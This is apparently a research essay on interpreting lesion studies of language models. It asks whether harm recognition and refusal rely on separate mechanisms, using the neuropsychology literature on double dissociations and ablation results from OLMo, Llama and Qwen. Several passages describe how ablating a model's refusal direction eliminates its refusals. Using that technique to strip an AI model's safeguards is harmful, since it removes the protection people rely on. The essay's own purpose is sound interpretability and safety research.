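Extreme doses can also create states that no input would produce, and a behaviour may then fail because later layers can't process them normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0), although both numbers are normal on their own.

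A partly abnormal internal state is harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, but it can also activate a normally inactive pathway, as patching can. The change may also leave the tested behaviour unchanged but alter another that nobody is measuring. A lesion that seems to affect only refusal could therefore have affected harm recognition in ways a narrow test would miss.

### Controls

Each problem calls for a different control:

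| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The two tasks decline at different rates as one resource shrinks | Dose-response curves for both tasks |
| Any lesion of that size would impair the task | Random lesions of matched size |
| One lesion does more overall damage than the other | Lesions matched on overall performance |
| One task is more fragile or closer to its ceiling | Tasks matched on difficulty |
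| Other components make up for the loss | Removing or freezing those components as well |
| The replacement value creates an abnormal state | Replacement values from matched requests, in graded doses |

To get dose-response curves, researchers damage each part at several strengths and measure both abilities each time. They can also plot each damaged copy's refusal score against its judgment score. If both abilities depend on a single resource, all the copies should fall on one curve that never slopes downwards, whichever part the researchers damaged. In the first example above, a copy with a judgment score between 0.10 and 0.95 would need a refusal score between 0.30 and 0.60, so a copy that scored 0.50 for judgment and 0.80 for refusal could not be on the curve.

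Psychologists call this approach state-trace analysis. A stricter test is useful because a single process can produce both one-way and double dissociations, as Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) report that much of the evidence for two processes in human reasoning disappears under more realistic assumptions, as does most of the evidence for two systems of category learning. But the plot can only show that more than one quantity varies. The interpreting and carrying components would also produce points off the curve, even though each serves more than one ability.

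Comparing a targeted lesion with a random one of the same size tests whether the choice of target matters. When Roll and colleagues zeroed one attention matrix in each of the first 13 layers of Gemma, its answers became about 90% shorter. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left their length almost unchanged. This control is easy to pass because damaging a random part of a model usually has little effect. Passing it shows that the target matters, but not that it matters for only one ability.

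A more demanding method is to match lesions on overall performance. Researchers could adjust two lesions until both lower the score on a general knowledge test equally, or change the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. Roll and colleagues matched 96 feed-forward lesions with attention lesions that had similar effects on the model's next-token predictions and final internal state. The paired lesions' symptom profiles still differed by a median of 27.2 percentage points. But each profile came from only 20 prompts, so two lesions with the same underlying effect could also differ considerably by chance.

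Gong and colleagues used a more convincing version of this control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, effect on the output and depth in the model. Their method identified the documented backups with an AUROC of about 0.94 when they removed the main heads, but averaged only 0.40, slightly worse than chance, when they removed the matched sets. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the result. A study of refusal could compare a lesion to the harm detector with similarly matched lesions elsewhere.

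The same study shows how to control for self-repair. After removing the main heads, Gong and colleagues froze the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the loss. The correct name's lead then fell sharply. If refusal survives the removal of a harm detector, researchers could repeat the removal while freezing the later components that changed most. If refusal then stops, its survival depended on those components compensating.

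Controlling for the replacement value is simpler in principle. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing outputs with zero because this can greatly change the size of the residual stream. They also suggest holding the rescaling factor fixed during an ablation. A replacement value other than zero has to differ enough from zero for the comparison to be informative. Roll and colleagues got similar results when they set weights to zero and when they replaced them with the average of the whole matrix, but those averages were so close to zero that the two lesions were nearly the same.

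To match the tasks on difficulty, researchers first need to avoid tasks on which the intact model scores at or near 100%. They might choose questions about harm that it answers correctly 80% of the time, and harmful requests that it refuses 80% of the time. Tasks with equal starting scores can still differ in how quickly damage lowers those scores. In the first example, both abilities started at 1.00 and then declined at very different rates. Researchers could therefore also apply a series of random lesions and keep only sets of questions and requests on which the two scores fall together.

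If targeted lesions then produced a crossover on those sets, a general difference in fragility probably would not explain it. The crossover could still come from two components that both abilities share, if each ability depended more on a different one, because random damage would affect both components and the two scores could fall together. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove each component completely, keep other components from compensating, and show that the other ability survives.

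## Whether double dissociation requires modules

Some critics make the more basic objection that researchers who infer modules from a double dissociation have assumed modules from the start. A module here is a component that contributes somewhat independently to the whole and can be damaged on its own. Davies lists modularity first among the working assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* adds a second assumption, that brain damage sometimes affects one component and leaves the rest intact. If both assumptions are true, opposite patterns of loss help to show which components exist. But the same patterns might also occur in a mind without such components, and researchers would then wrongly infer modules from them.

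The objection is partly right. Shallice accepted that inferring modules from double dissociations requires an extra premise, which Ganis and Chater (1991) quote in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?* The premise is that damage to systems without modules does not produce double dissociations. This does not assume that the mind is modular, and researchers can test it by building systems without modules, damaging them and checking how often double dissociations appear. The argument becomes circular only if researchers use their belief in modules to decide which results count.

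### The search for purer cases

Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argued in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001) that researchers do this. They examined the standard example of separate modules for reading. Patients rarely lose one ability and nothing else, so researchers need rules for excluding those whose damage seems to have spread. Supporters of rival theories define the modules differently, and each group looks for purer cases. The list of exclusions therefore keeps growing, researchers never agree on which cases are pure, and they keep dividing the mind into more modules.

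The same could happen with language models. Suppose that removing a set of "harm features" makes a model worse at judging harm but also stops it from declining to transcribe audio. A researcher who already believes in modules could say that the set included some refusal features by mistake, and drop features until the unwanted effect disappeared. If the remaining features affected judgments about violence but not fraud, the researcher could conclude that there are two harm modules. Reasoning this way, the researcher would never count any result as evidence against modules, so it helps to state in advance how to choose what to remove and what result would show that the two abilities share a mechanism.

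### Double dissociations without modules

Shallice himself described a double dissociation without modules, in a passage that Davies quotes. Two patients have blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. Each has lost cells that the other still has, but those cells do the same job for different patches of the visual field and, in Shallice's words, "do not lie within different discrete functional units".

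The crossover Khindkar and Povarova found in Gemma, between refusals of harmful requests and refusals of requests about the model itself, could be similar. The two sets of features they removed may belong to two modules, or may cover different parts of a single range of requests the model has learned to refuse. In the second case, researchers could probably find many other pairs that dissociate just as well, such as refusals about drugs and refusals about fraud.

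Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that use the same mechanism, except that each also needs one tiny component of its own. Damage to either component ruins one task and spares the other, so even tasks that share almost everything can show an extreme double dissociation. Chater compares this to one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts and another with the reverse; their allergies would not show that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

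Each task in this example has a part of its own, but that part may be small. If judging harm and refusing shared every component except the few that each uses to put its result into words, they would doubly dissociate, but few people would call them separate mechanisms.

In another of Chater's examples, neither task has a component of its own, and the two dissociate only because they have different backups. People usually write on a blackboard and pick fruit while standing, and use their dominant hand for both. If they injure that hand, they can no longer write but can pick fruit with the other one. If they injure their legs instead, they can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair.

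Language models sometimes compensate for an ablated component, so they could produce this pattern too. Suppose that refusal and harm judgment share two components, and that refusal has a backup for one while harm judgment has a backup for the other. Completely removing each component in turn would produce a double dissociation, unless researchers also disabled the backups.

### What happens when researchers damage small networks

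In 1978, Wood described a small network that stored two patterns, which differed at only two units. Ablating either unit damaged the memory of one pattern, even though each memory was spread across all the network's connections. Ganis and Chater report Shallice's response that, in a convincing counterexample, no single neuron should have much influence on the output, and researchers should not select the damaged neurons with "some complex algorithm" based on the dissociation they want to explain.

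Ganis and Chater designed a network to meet both conditions. It draws spirals or loops by repeating the calculation

next value = λ × current value × (1 − previous value),

where λ is the strength of the network's feedback. The network draws a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. A large group of units does the work of each unit in the basic design, so no single unit matters much. Damage that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections weakens the feedback, and the opposite kind of damage strengthens it. A change of 5% is enough to remove one ability:

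| Change in feedback | λ when drawing a spiral | λ when drawing a loop | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 2.05 | None |
| 5% weaker | 1.85 | 1.95 | Loops |
| 5% stronger | 2.05 | 2.15 | Spirals |

This crossover can occur even though both tasks depend on a single quantity, because damage can strengthen the feedback as well as weaken it.

A language model might have a similar quantity, such as a general bias towards saying "No". Suppose researchers test only harmful requests, and measure recognition with Zhao and colleagues' task, in which the model should answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A lesion that strengthens the bias spares refusals but makes the model answer "No" in the task, so the model seems unable to recognize harm. A lesion that weakens the bias ends refusals, but the model still answers "Certainly". Tests on harmless requests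 could expose the bias, because a model with a strong bias would tend to refuse them and a model with a weak bias would tend to call them harmful.

Ganis and Chater concede that one such network does not show that large, brain-like networks behave this way. They also suggest testing whether a system can perform both tasks at once. Their kind of network generally can't, because λ can't be above and below 2 at the same time. A chat model can call a request dangerous and decline it in the same reply, but it writes those statements one after the other, so this doesn't pass the test.

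Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule and an exception. The networks had to copy a string of eight binary digits, but flip the last three digits if the first four were all 0 or all 1. There were 224 strings that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. They then damaged the networks in various ways. A typical network, with 16 hidden units between its inputs and outputs, made these errors:

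| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Scaling weights randomly | 37.1% | 100.0% |
| Adding noise to weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing hidden unit 1 | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing hidden unit 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing connection 1 | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing connection 2 | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Two lesions, each removing a single connection, were enough to produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater explain that a few units and connections happened to be crucial, even though the network had twice as many hidden units as it needed. The network therefore fails Shallice's condition that no single part should matter much. The crucial parts did not carry out the rule or the exception by themselves. When the damage was spread across all the weights, the exceptions always suffered more, so there was no double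 dissociation.

Plaut (1995) found double dissociations in a more complex network that learned to read words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, Plaut suggested that concrete and abstract words differ in how many features make up their meanings. Damage to connections near the spelling input mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to later connections that refine the meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Random damage to either set could also impair either kind of word, so a deficit did not reliably indicate where the damage was.

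Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, measured how much the effects of random damage vary. They trained a network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged copies, each missing a different random 3% of its connections. Accuracy on each type of word roughly followed a bell curve, and accuracy on one type only partly predicted accuracy on another. Some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, while others did the reverse, even though the network had a single mechanism and the damage was equally severe.

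The 1,065 copies form 566,580 pairs, so a pattern that appears in only one pair in 100,000 should still occur about six times. Some of the variation may come from the small number of irregular nouns. The intact network got only 20 right, so each error changed the score by five percentage points. Even so, Juola and Plunkett usefully point out that researchers can damage the same network repeatedly and report the average effect of a kind of lesion instead of a few striking cases.

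### Modules that lesions fail to reveal

The inference can also fail when a system does have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged systematically, and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically do not reveal its modules.

A simple circuit shows how a double dissociation can suggest the wrong modules. Suppose a supply unit powers a display unit with a red lamp and a green lamp, using a separate converter for each lamp. Breaking one converter puts out only the red lamp, and breaking the other puts out only the green one. An investigator who saw only the lamps would infer a red system and a green system, but the actual modules are the supply and the display. Removing either module puts out both lamps, which looks like damage to a single system.

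Dividing a network into structural modules doesn't guarantee that each will specialize in a function. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that modules in artificial networks generally specialized reliably only when the structural division was extreme. Failure to find a double dissociation between harm recognition and refusal would therefore be weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

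### How likely the pattern is without modules

Davies replies that the counterexamples show only that separate modules cannot be deduced from a double dissociation. Cognitive neuropsychology never relied on that deduction, Davies argues, and a double dissociation can still be weighed as evidence. Davies notes that critics have written papers with titles such as "Why double dissociations don't mean much" but none called "Reaction times don't mean much", although reaction times do not prove theories either.

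The critics Ganis and Chater think double dissociations are interesting data but have no special status. Chater adds that even a one-way dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. For example, some patients can still read real words but struggle with made-up ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

Researchers don't yet know how often a system without modules would produce a double dissociation. In a large language model, the frequency depends heavily on how they choose the lesions.

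If lesions are random, a lesion in a larger model is less likely to harm mostly one task by chance. Suppose that removing a connection harms one of two tasks, with equal probability. If a lesion removes 16 connections, at least three-quarters of the harm will fall on the same task about 8% of the time. If it removes 1,600, such an uneven split is practically impossible. This assumes that all connections matter equally, but one or two neurons were dominant in each of Ahmad and colleagues' models, so even a large model can fail Shallice's condition that no neuron should matter much.

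Studies of refusal usually fail his other condition too, because researchers search for components that have a particular effect. Suppose that a model has 10,000 features, and that removing any one of them reduces performance on tasks A and B by separate random amounts. Each amount follows a bell curve with an average of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.5. There are no modules, because no group of features stands apart from the rest. Researchers rank the features by how much more they matter to task A than to task B, then remove 250 from one end of the list or the other:

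| Features removed | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 at random | 250 | 250 |
| 250 that matter most to A relative to B | 457 | 43 |
| 250 that matter most to B relative to A | 43 | 457 |

The search produces a large crossover without any modules. Testing the model on new requests would not reveal this, because each feature's effects are real and would appear again. Larger lesions would be more informative. Removing the half of the list that matters more to task A would reduce performance on A only about 1.8 times as much as on B, compared with more than 10 times for the top 250 features. If each task had its own module, the lesion would stay selective until it had removed the whole module.

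A double dissociation is therefore weak evidence for modules, in a model of any size, if researchers found the two lesions by searching for them. The evidence is stronger if the lesions also have effects that the search did not select for.

### Modules for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide this stronger kind of evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose neurons for their importance to one task, lesioned them, and tested the effect on other tasks. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Different brain networks support these domains in people.

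Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying how much its activity differed between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that activity. They selected the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported each task. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the other problem in the pair. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

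| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. But the search alone can't explain the overall gap. If a neuron's effects on different tasks were unrelated, as in the example with 10,000 features, choosing neurons for one task would not predict which other tasks were impaired most. Similar wording within each domain probably doesn't explain the gap either. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the neurons they used, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity scored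 at most 0.39.

The ablation method could have hidden some damage. Swapping a neuron's activity between two similar problems changes little unless the neuron responds to the difference between them. The sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same form, so swapping would barely change the activity of neurons that respond to this form. Those neurons would look unimportant for arithmetic even if the model needed them.

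In Qwen2.5 32B only, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity, which avoids this problem. Under all three methods, ablating a domain's neurons did more damage inside the domain than outside it. Swapping caused much larger losses than the other two methods, partly because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. For formal-reasoning neurons, swapping caused a loss of 32.9 points within the domain and 2.7 in other domains, compared with 8.0 and 0.6 for averages and 6.2 and 0.7 for zeros.

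Larger lesions were less selective. In the same model, swapping the top 0.05% of a task's neurons did 12.9 times as much damage to tasks in the same domain as to tasks in other domains. For the top 5%, the ratio was only 2.6. The model seems to have a small core of specialized neurons for each domain and many others that several domains share, so its modularity is a matter of degree.

### An index of double dissociation

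Modules may also consist of combinations of neurons. Suppose that one task depends on the sum of two neurons' activities and another depends on the difference between them. Removing either neuron harms both tasks. Removing the sum while preserving the difference harms only the task that uses the sum. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations, using subspaces, which are sets of one or more directions. They ablated one subspace for each task and calculated a double dissociation index:

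index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss,

with negative results set to zero. Suppose that a harm lesion lowers a model's score for judging harm by 0.60 and its score for refusal by 0.10, while a refusal lesion lowers refusal by 0.50 and harm judgment by 0.05. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The index is only as reliable as the scores used to calculate it. Khindkar and Povarova counted refusals by matching phrases, and their results for the two kinds of request give an index of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Their compliance scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, give only 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03.

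Saha and colleagues used the index on small recurrent networks. In one type of network, they compared two tasks: responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Ablating individual units gave an index of 0, while ablating subspaces gave 0.47. Researchers who ablate individual units and find no double dissociation may therefore have missed one that ablating subspaces would reveal.

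Because the method searches for the best subspaces, Saha and colleagues tested whether the search could produce the result by itself. In networks trained to judge either motion or colour, the subspaces they found had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for comparable random subspaces and 0.010 for subspaces found with shuffled labels. The result therefore depends on some real difference between the tasks, but such differences can exist without distinct modules, as the example with 10,000 features shows.

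Saha and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining a network as modular if ablating one subspace impairs only the first of two computations and ablating another impairs only the second. A double dissociation then shows modularity by definition, but modularity in this sense is a weaker claim than the traditional one, that the system is built from distinct components.

In the motion and colour networks, one direction predicted the motion signal well and another, nearly perpendicular to it, predicted the colour signal well, but ablating either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Ablating 15-dimensional subspaces instead reduced accuracy on the intended task by about 39% and barely affected the other task. Ablating a single harm direction in a language model could similarly fail to damage a mechanism that uses many directions.

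The evidence from language models is weaker. For these models, Saha and colleagues tested whether sentences with similar grammar were close together in one subspace and sentences with similar meanings were close together in another. They did not ablate subspaces or calculate the index. Like a successful probe, their result shows that the two kinds of information are separable but not that the model uses them separately.

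### Different domains and successive steps

Evidence of modules for broad domains does not settle whether harm recognition and refusal are separate. None of Han and colleagues' tasks required a model to refuse or to judge whether a request could cause harm. The closest tasks involved judging whether actions were moral or socially appropriate. These tasks belonged to social reasoning, the domain with the weakest evidence for a module.

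Recognizing harm and refusing may be successive steps in responding to the same request, whereas grammar and arithmetic are different kinds of problem. A closer comparison would be a test of whether a model uses separate neurons to read the numbers in a sum and to add them.

Han and colleagues suggest that modules develop because they prevent learning in one domain from disrupting another. The pressure to form modules may be weaker for harm recognition and refusal. Most harmful requests in safety training call for a refusal, so changes that improve one ability may often improve the other. Harmless requests that a model must decline for other reasons could create some pressure to separate them.

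Saha and colleagues' results suggest that the index will be low if one ability depends on the other. They compared choosing the stronger of two stimuli with a version of the task that also required memory, because it added a delay between the stimuli. The highest index was 0.052 in one type of network and 0 in another. Refusing harmful requests could likewise consist of recognizing harm and then taking a further step.

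In that case, the index would be low even if the further step had its own module. Suppose removing the recognizer lowers both harm judgment and refusals of harmful requests by 0.60. The unintended loss is at least as large as the smaller intended loss, so the index is 0 no matter how selective the refusal lesion is. If the second task were refusals on other grounds, the index could be as high as 0.60.

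## What one model or one lesion can show about others

Even if a study applied all these controls and found a clean double dissociation between judging harm and refusing on other grounds, the result would come from one model and two lesions. Whether it applied to other models would depend on how similar they are inside. Neuropsychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether findings from one patient apply to others, because some of their most influential findings come from patients as unusual as HM and KF.

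### The case for studying patients one at a time

Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, argued for studying brain-injured patients individually instead of averaging their scores. Injuries differ even among patients with the same diagnosis, so an average may not describe any of them. If one patient scores 90% on short-term memory and 10% on long-term memory, and another has the opposite scores, their average is 50% on both, which hides the double dissociation and makes them look as if they both have a moderate general impairment. Davies quotes Caramazza as saying that grouping patients without identical damage produces "meaningless entities".

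Generalizing from single patients requires assuming that all normal members of a population share one functional architecture, an assumption called universality. If all the patients had the same system before injury, each patient's pattern of losses can be used to test the same theory. The theory gains support if it can explain the pattern of every patient in a series as the result of some damage to the system it describes.

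One patient can also count heavily against a theory. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, quotes Caramazza and Coltheart's claim that "a single patient can refute some hypothesis about cognitive architecture", but replies that researchers faced with such a patient are more likely to modify the hypothesis than abandon it. McGeer adds that the objection about circular reasoning applies to universality as well as to modules.

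Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, rejected the claim that only studies of single patients can reveal normal function. They thought it more useful to ask how best to generalize from patients than to argue over studying groups or individuals.

### Rare cases and individual differences

Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, objected that striking dissociations are rare and may be statistical aberrations. Researchers go through many ordinary patients to find one interesting case, then lose track of how many they passed over. Such a case proves that a pattern can occur, which is important if it is impossible under the prevailing theory, as with KF. To conclude from the pattern how everyone's mind works, researchers must also assume that injuries vary a great deal between people while minds hardly vary at all. Goldberg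 thought the assumption about minds was probably wrong.

Goldberg, a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult, reported that when he was tired he lost English words for household objects but kept abstract ones, while in Russian he lost scientific terms but kept most everyday words. If he had a stroke, an examiner might report a dissociation between concrete and abstract words that came only from his personal history. He compared a general brain injury to a flood that covers the valleys and spares the peaks, so that differences of degree look like the loss of one ability and the survival of another.

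*Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption* (Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito, 2017) gives an example from anatomy. In 1564 the surgeon Leonardo Botallo described a passage in the heart that he believed everyone had. The passage is a fetal structure that normally disappears, but it had persisted in the few hearts where he saw it.

Healthy brains also vary in ways that affect behaviour. Most people mark the middle of a line slightly too far left. In one study that Bartolomeo and colleagues describe, the size of this error was related to the volume of a nerve tract in the right hemisphere. Three participants erred to the right instead, and their corresponding tract was larger in the left hemisphere. An injury to the right hemisphere might therefore affect these three differently from the others.

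A further problem is that healthy people also do better on some tasks than on others, so a patient's uneven scores may be unremarkable. Bartolomeo and colleagues point to statistical methods by Crawford and Garthwaite for comparing a single patient with a group of healthy people. In the simplest test of this kind, researchers calculate each person's difference between the two tasks and then

t = (patient's difference − healthy average) ÷ (s × √(1 + 1/n)),

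where n is the number of healthy people and s is the standard deviation of their differences. The term 1/n allows for the uncertainty of an average based on few people.

Suppose ten healthy people have an average difference of 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and a patient has a difference of 11. If researchers treated those ten as the whole population, the patient would be 11 / 5 = 2.2 standard deviations from the average, and only 2.8% of healthy people would have a difference that large. The test instead gives t = 11 / (5 × √1.1) = 2.10 with nine degrees of freedom, which raises the figure to about 6.5%, so the apparent dissociation no longer meets the usual 5% standard.

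### Many prompts, one model

This difficulty is much smaller with language models because researchers can test a model before damaging it, and the copies they damage start out identical.

Testing a model on more prompts is like giving one patient more trials. A thousand prompts can show precisely what a lesion does to that model, but not how many other models would respond the same way.

Testing a few models doesn't establish much about others either. If 63% of all models lacked a pattern, three models chosen at random would still all show it about 5% of the time (0.37³). Researchers who found the pattern in all three therefore could not confidently rule out that most models lack it. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they studied. By the same reasoning, up to about a fifth of models could lack one. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 13 models came from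 only five families and related models are not independent cases.

Reblitz-Richardson found an exception in GPT-OSS 20B. Removing one candidate direction reversed only 4% of its refusals, and removing another reversed none. Removing a third direction ended 88% of them, but only by making the model's text incoherent.

### The same lesion in OLMo and Llama

Reblitz-Richardson also made the clearest comparison of one kind of lesion across model families. The lesion edited the weights of one layer so that the layer could no longer write along the model's refusal direction. In OLMo 3, this reduced refusals from 25% to 0% on a mixture of borderline and harmful requests but barely changed accuracy on moral judgment, which went from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on moral judgment fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Removing random directions of the same size from Llama left accuracy near 0.747.

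The 25% for OLMo came from an easier set of requests than Llama's refusal rate did, so the two are not comparable. Reblitz-Richardson also tested three models on one set of harmful requests:

| Model | Depth of the lesion | Harmful requests refused | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 59% of the layers | 57.5% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 100% → 0% | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 90% → 47.5% | 0.75 → 0.604 |

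The judgment test had only 48 questions, and Llama's correct answers fell from 36 to 29. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 6 to 25 percentage points. Removing random directions hardly changed the score. This is good evidence that the loss depended on which direction was removed, but it can't show whether Llama would lose as much on other moral questions.

With the lesion at half strength, Llama gave four fewer correct answers (interval 2 to 17 points) but still refused 90% of the harmful requests. So a lesion aimed at refusal damaged Llama's moral judgment first.

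These results would form a double dissociation if OLMo and Llama were two patients, but they can show separate mechanisms only if both models had the same architecture before the damage. After the full lesion, OLMo judges as well as before but never refuses. After the half-strength lesion, Llama refuses as often as before but judges worse. The results also cross over, since the lesioned OLMo is better than the lesioned Llama at judgment and worse at refusal. However, nominally the same lesion affected the two models differently, which is a reason to doubt that they had the same architecture.

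Averaging across the three models would hide how much they differ. Moral judgment fell by about 6 points on average, but it rose slightly in OLMo and fell by about 15 points in Llama. Caramazza's objection to group averages applies here and is a reason to report each model separately.

OLMo alone is a counterexample to the claim that a model must lose moral judgment when it loses refusal. Llama's result shows that OLMo's pattern is not universal, but the counterexample still holds. Neither result directly concerns harm recognition, which is narrower than moral judgment.

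### Architecture, training or depth

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the contrast to the information that refusal uses in each model family. The patching experiments suggested that refusal in OLMo relies mainly on information about harm, while refusal in Llama relies on moral content about as much as moral judgment does. If so, Llama's refusal direction carries moral content, and removing that direction would also impair moral judgment.

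The other two models add little support. In Qwen2.5 7B, patching moral content reproduced 54% of the full patch's effect on refusal, more than the 38% from a harm direction alone. With 19 pairs of requests, the difference between refusal and judgment was too uncertain to interpret (0.12, interval −0.04 to 0.25). The only evidence from GPT-OSS is that its refusal direction resembles a harm direction, which does not show that refusal uses harm information. The explanation therefore depends largely on Llama, the only model with both a clearly broad use of moral content and a large loss of judgment.

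The depth of the lesions suggests another explanation, because models with earlier lesions lost more moral judgment. A change at an earlier layer passes through more later layers, so it has more chances to affect other abilities. Llama's random ablations make general disruption unlikely, but they don't show the effect of removing OLMo's refusal direction at 41% of its depth. Reblitz-Richardson chose each model's layer separately and does not report this ablation at matched depths.

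Depth has already accounted for much of one apparent difference between these families. Reblitz-Richardson compared how much the refusal signal changed when a patch added harmful content and when a patch removed it:

asymmetry = (size of adding effect − size of removing effect) ÷ (sum of the two sizes).

At layer 16, the two effects reported earlier for Llama give an asymmetry of 0.128 / 0.156 = 0.82, which is 1.03 higher than OLMo's. At layer 12, the asymmetry was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, a difference of only 0.26, and the intervals overlapped. Both models have 32 layers, so layer 16 is equally deep in each, but Llama seems to have decided to refuse before that layer and OLMo does not. The same layer can therefore correspond to different stages of the decision.

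The information that refusal uses also looks different at layer 12. These are the shares of the full patch's effect that moral content reproduced:

| Model and layer | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMo 3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The gap between refusal and judgment in OLMo shrinks from 0.42 at layer 16 to 0.10 at layer 12, so OLMo's refusal looks much less selective at the earlier layer. The two families still differ at layer 12, where moral content influences refusal about twice as much in Llama as in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several defensible choices.

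Any remaining difference could come from the models' design or their training. Functional architecture in the neuropsychologists' sense includes whatever organization a model has learned, so two models with the same design could have different functional architectures. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the models differ in family, size, tokenizer and type of training all at once, and suggests varying one of these at a time.

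Earlier results make training a plausible cause. Nguyen and colleagues changed which requests a base model refused by training it in different ways, and Labunets traced features of the refusal direction to repetition in the training data. Researchers could give one base model two kinds of refusal training, then remove the refusal direction from each version at several depths. If only one version lost moral judgment at every depth, training would be the likely cause. If both versions lost it only after removal at early layers, the likely cause would be depth.

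Two lesions aimed at the same target can also have different effects within one model. Editing OLMo's weights to remove the refusal direction ended its refusals, but removing that direction from its internal states at one layer did not. A conclusion about removing the refusal direction therefore needs to specify how and where the researchers removed it.

### Lesions found by search

A lesion found by searching may not generalize even to another task in the same model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia. The researchers had 11 models tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. For each task, they looked for lesions that would produce Broca's aphasia (short, broken phrases), Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with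 little content) or aphasia of any type.

A classifier trained partly on transcripts of real speakers judged the answers. The search ranked the heads by their individual effects and disabled more of them until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%. It then restored the heads that were not needed for the result. The search produced the intended pattern in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

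Only one of those 54 lesions, a set of 31 heads in GPT-2 XL, also produced its intended type of aphasia on the other task, which its search had not used. The lesions did damage language more widely. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the lesioned models typically got 4 right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models.

After lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, the classifier found the intended type in only 1 of 139 answers. This is probably not because it can't recognize aphasia in new answers. When the researchers steered the same models, without lesions, along directions computed from patients' transcripts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts.

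A more likely reason is that the search judged each lesion by a single answer to a single prompt. The lesions were finely tuned to that answer. Restoring one head's normal output while the model read the prompt usually removed the aphasia pattern, but most of the resulting answers were garbled. Other search methods had the same problem, and across all of them only 24 of 282 successful lesions worked on the other task.

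Studies of refusal usually choose lesions using several prompts, so their results should be less fragile. Khindkar and Povarova, for example, also tested their lesions on new prompts from the same categories, though this is a weaker test than changing the task.

### Held-out tests and failed lesions

Testing lesions on new requests helps protect against mistaking chance for a real effect. Suppose a model refuses each harmful request with a probability of 80%, and that 1,000 lesions change which requests it refuses but not this probability. On any set of 20 requests, each lesion has about a 0.26% chance of leaving 10 or fewer refusals, so two or three of the 1,000 would seem to reduce refusals from 80% to 50% or less. On 20 new requests, the same lesions would leave about 16 refusals, as many as the model would give without a lesion.

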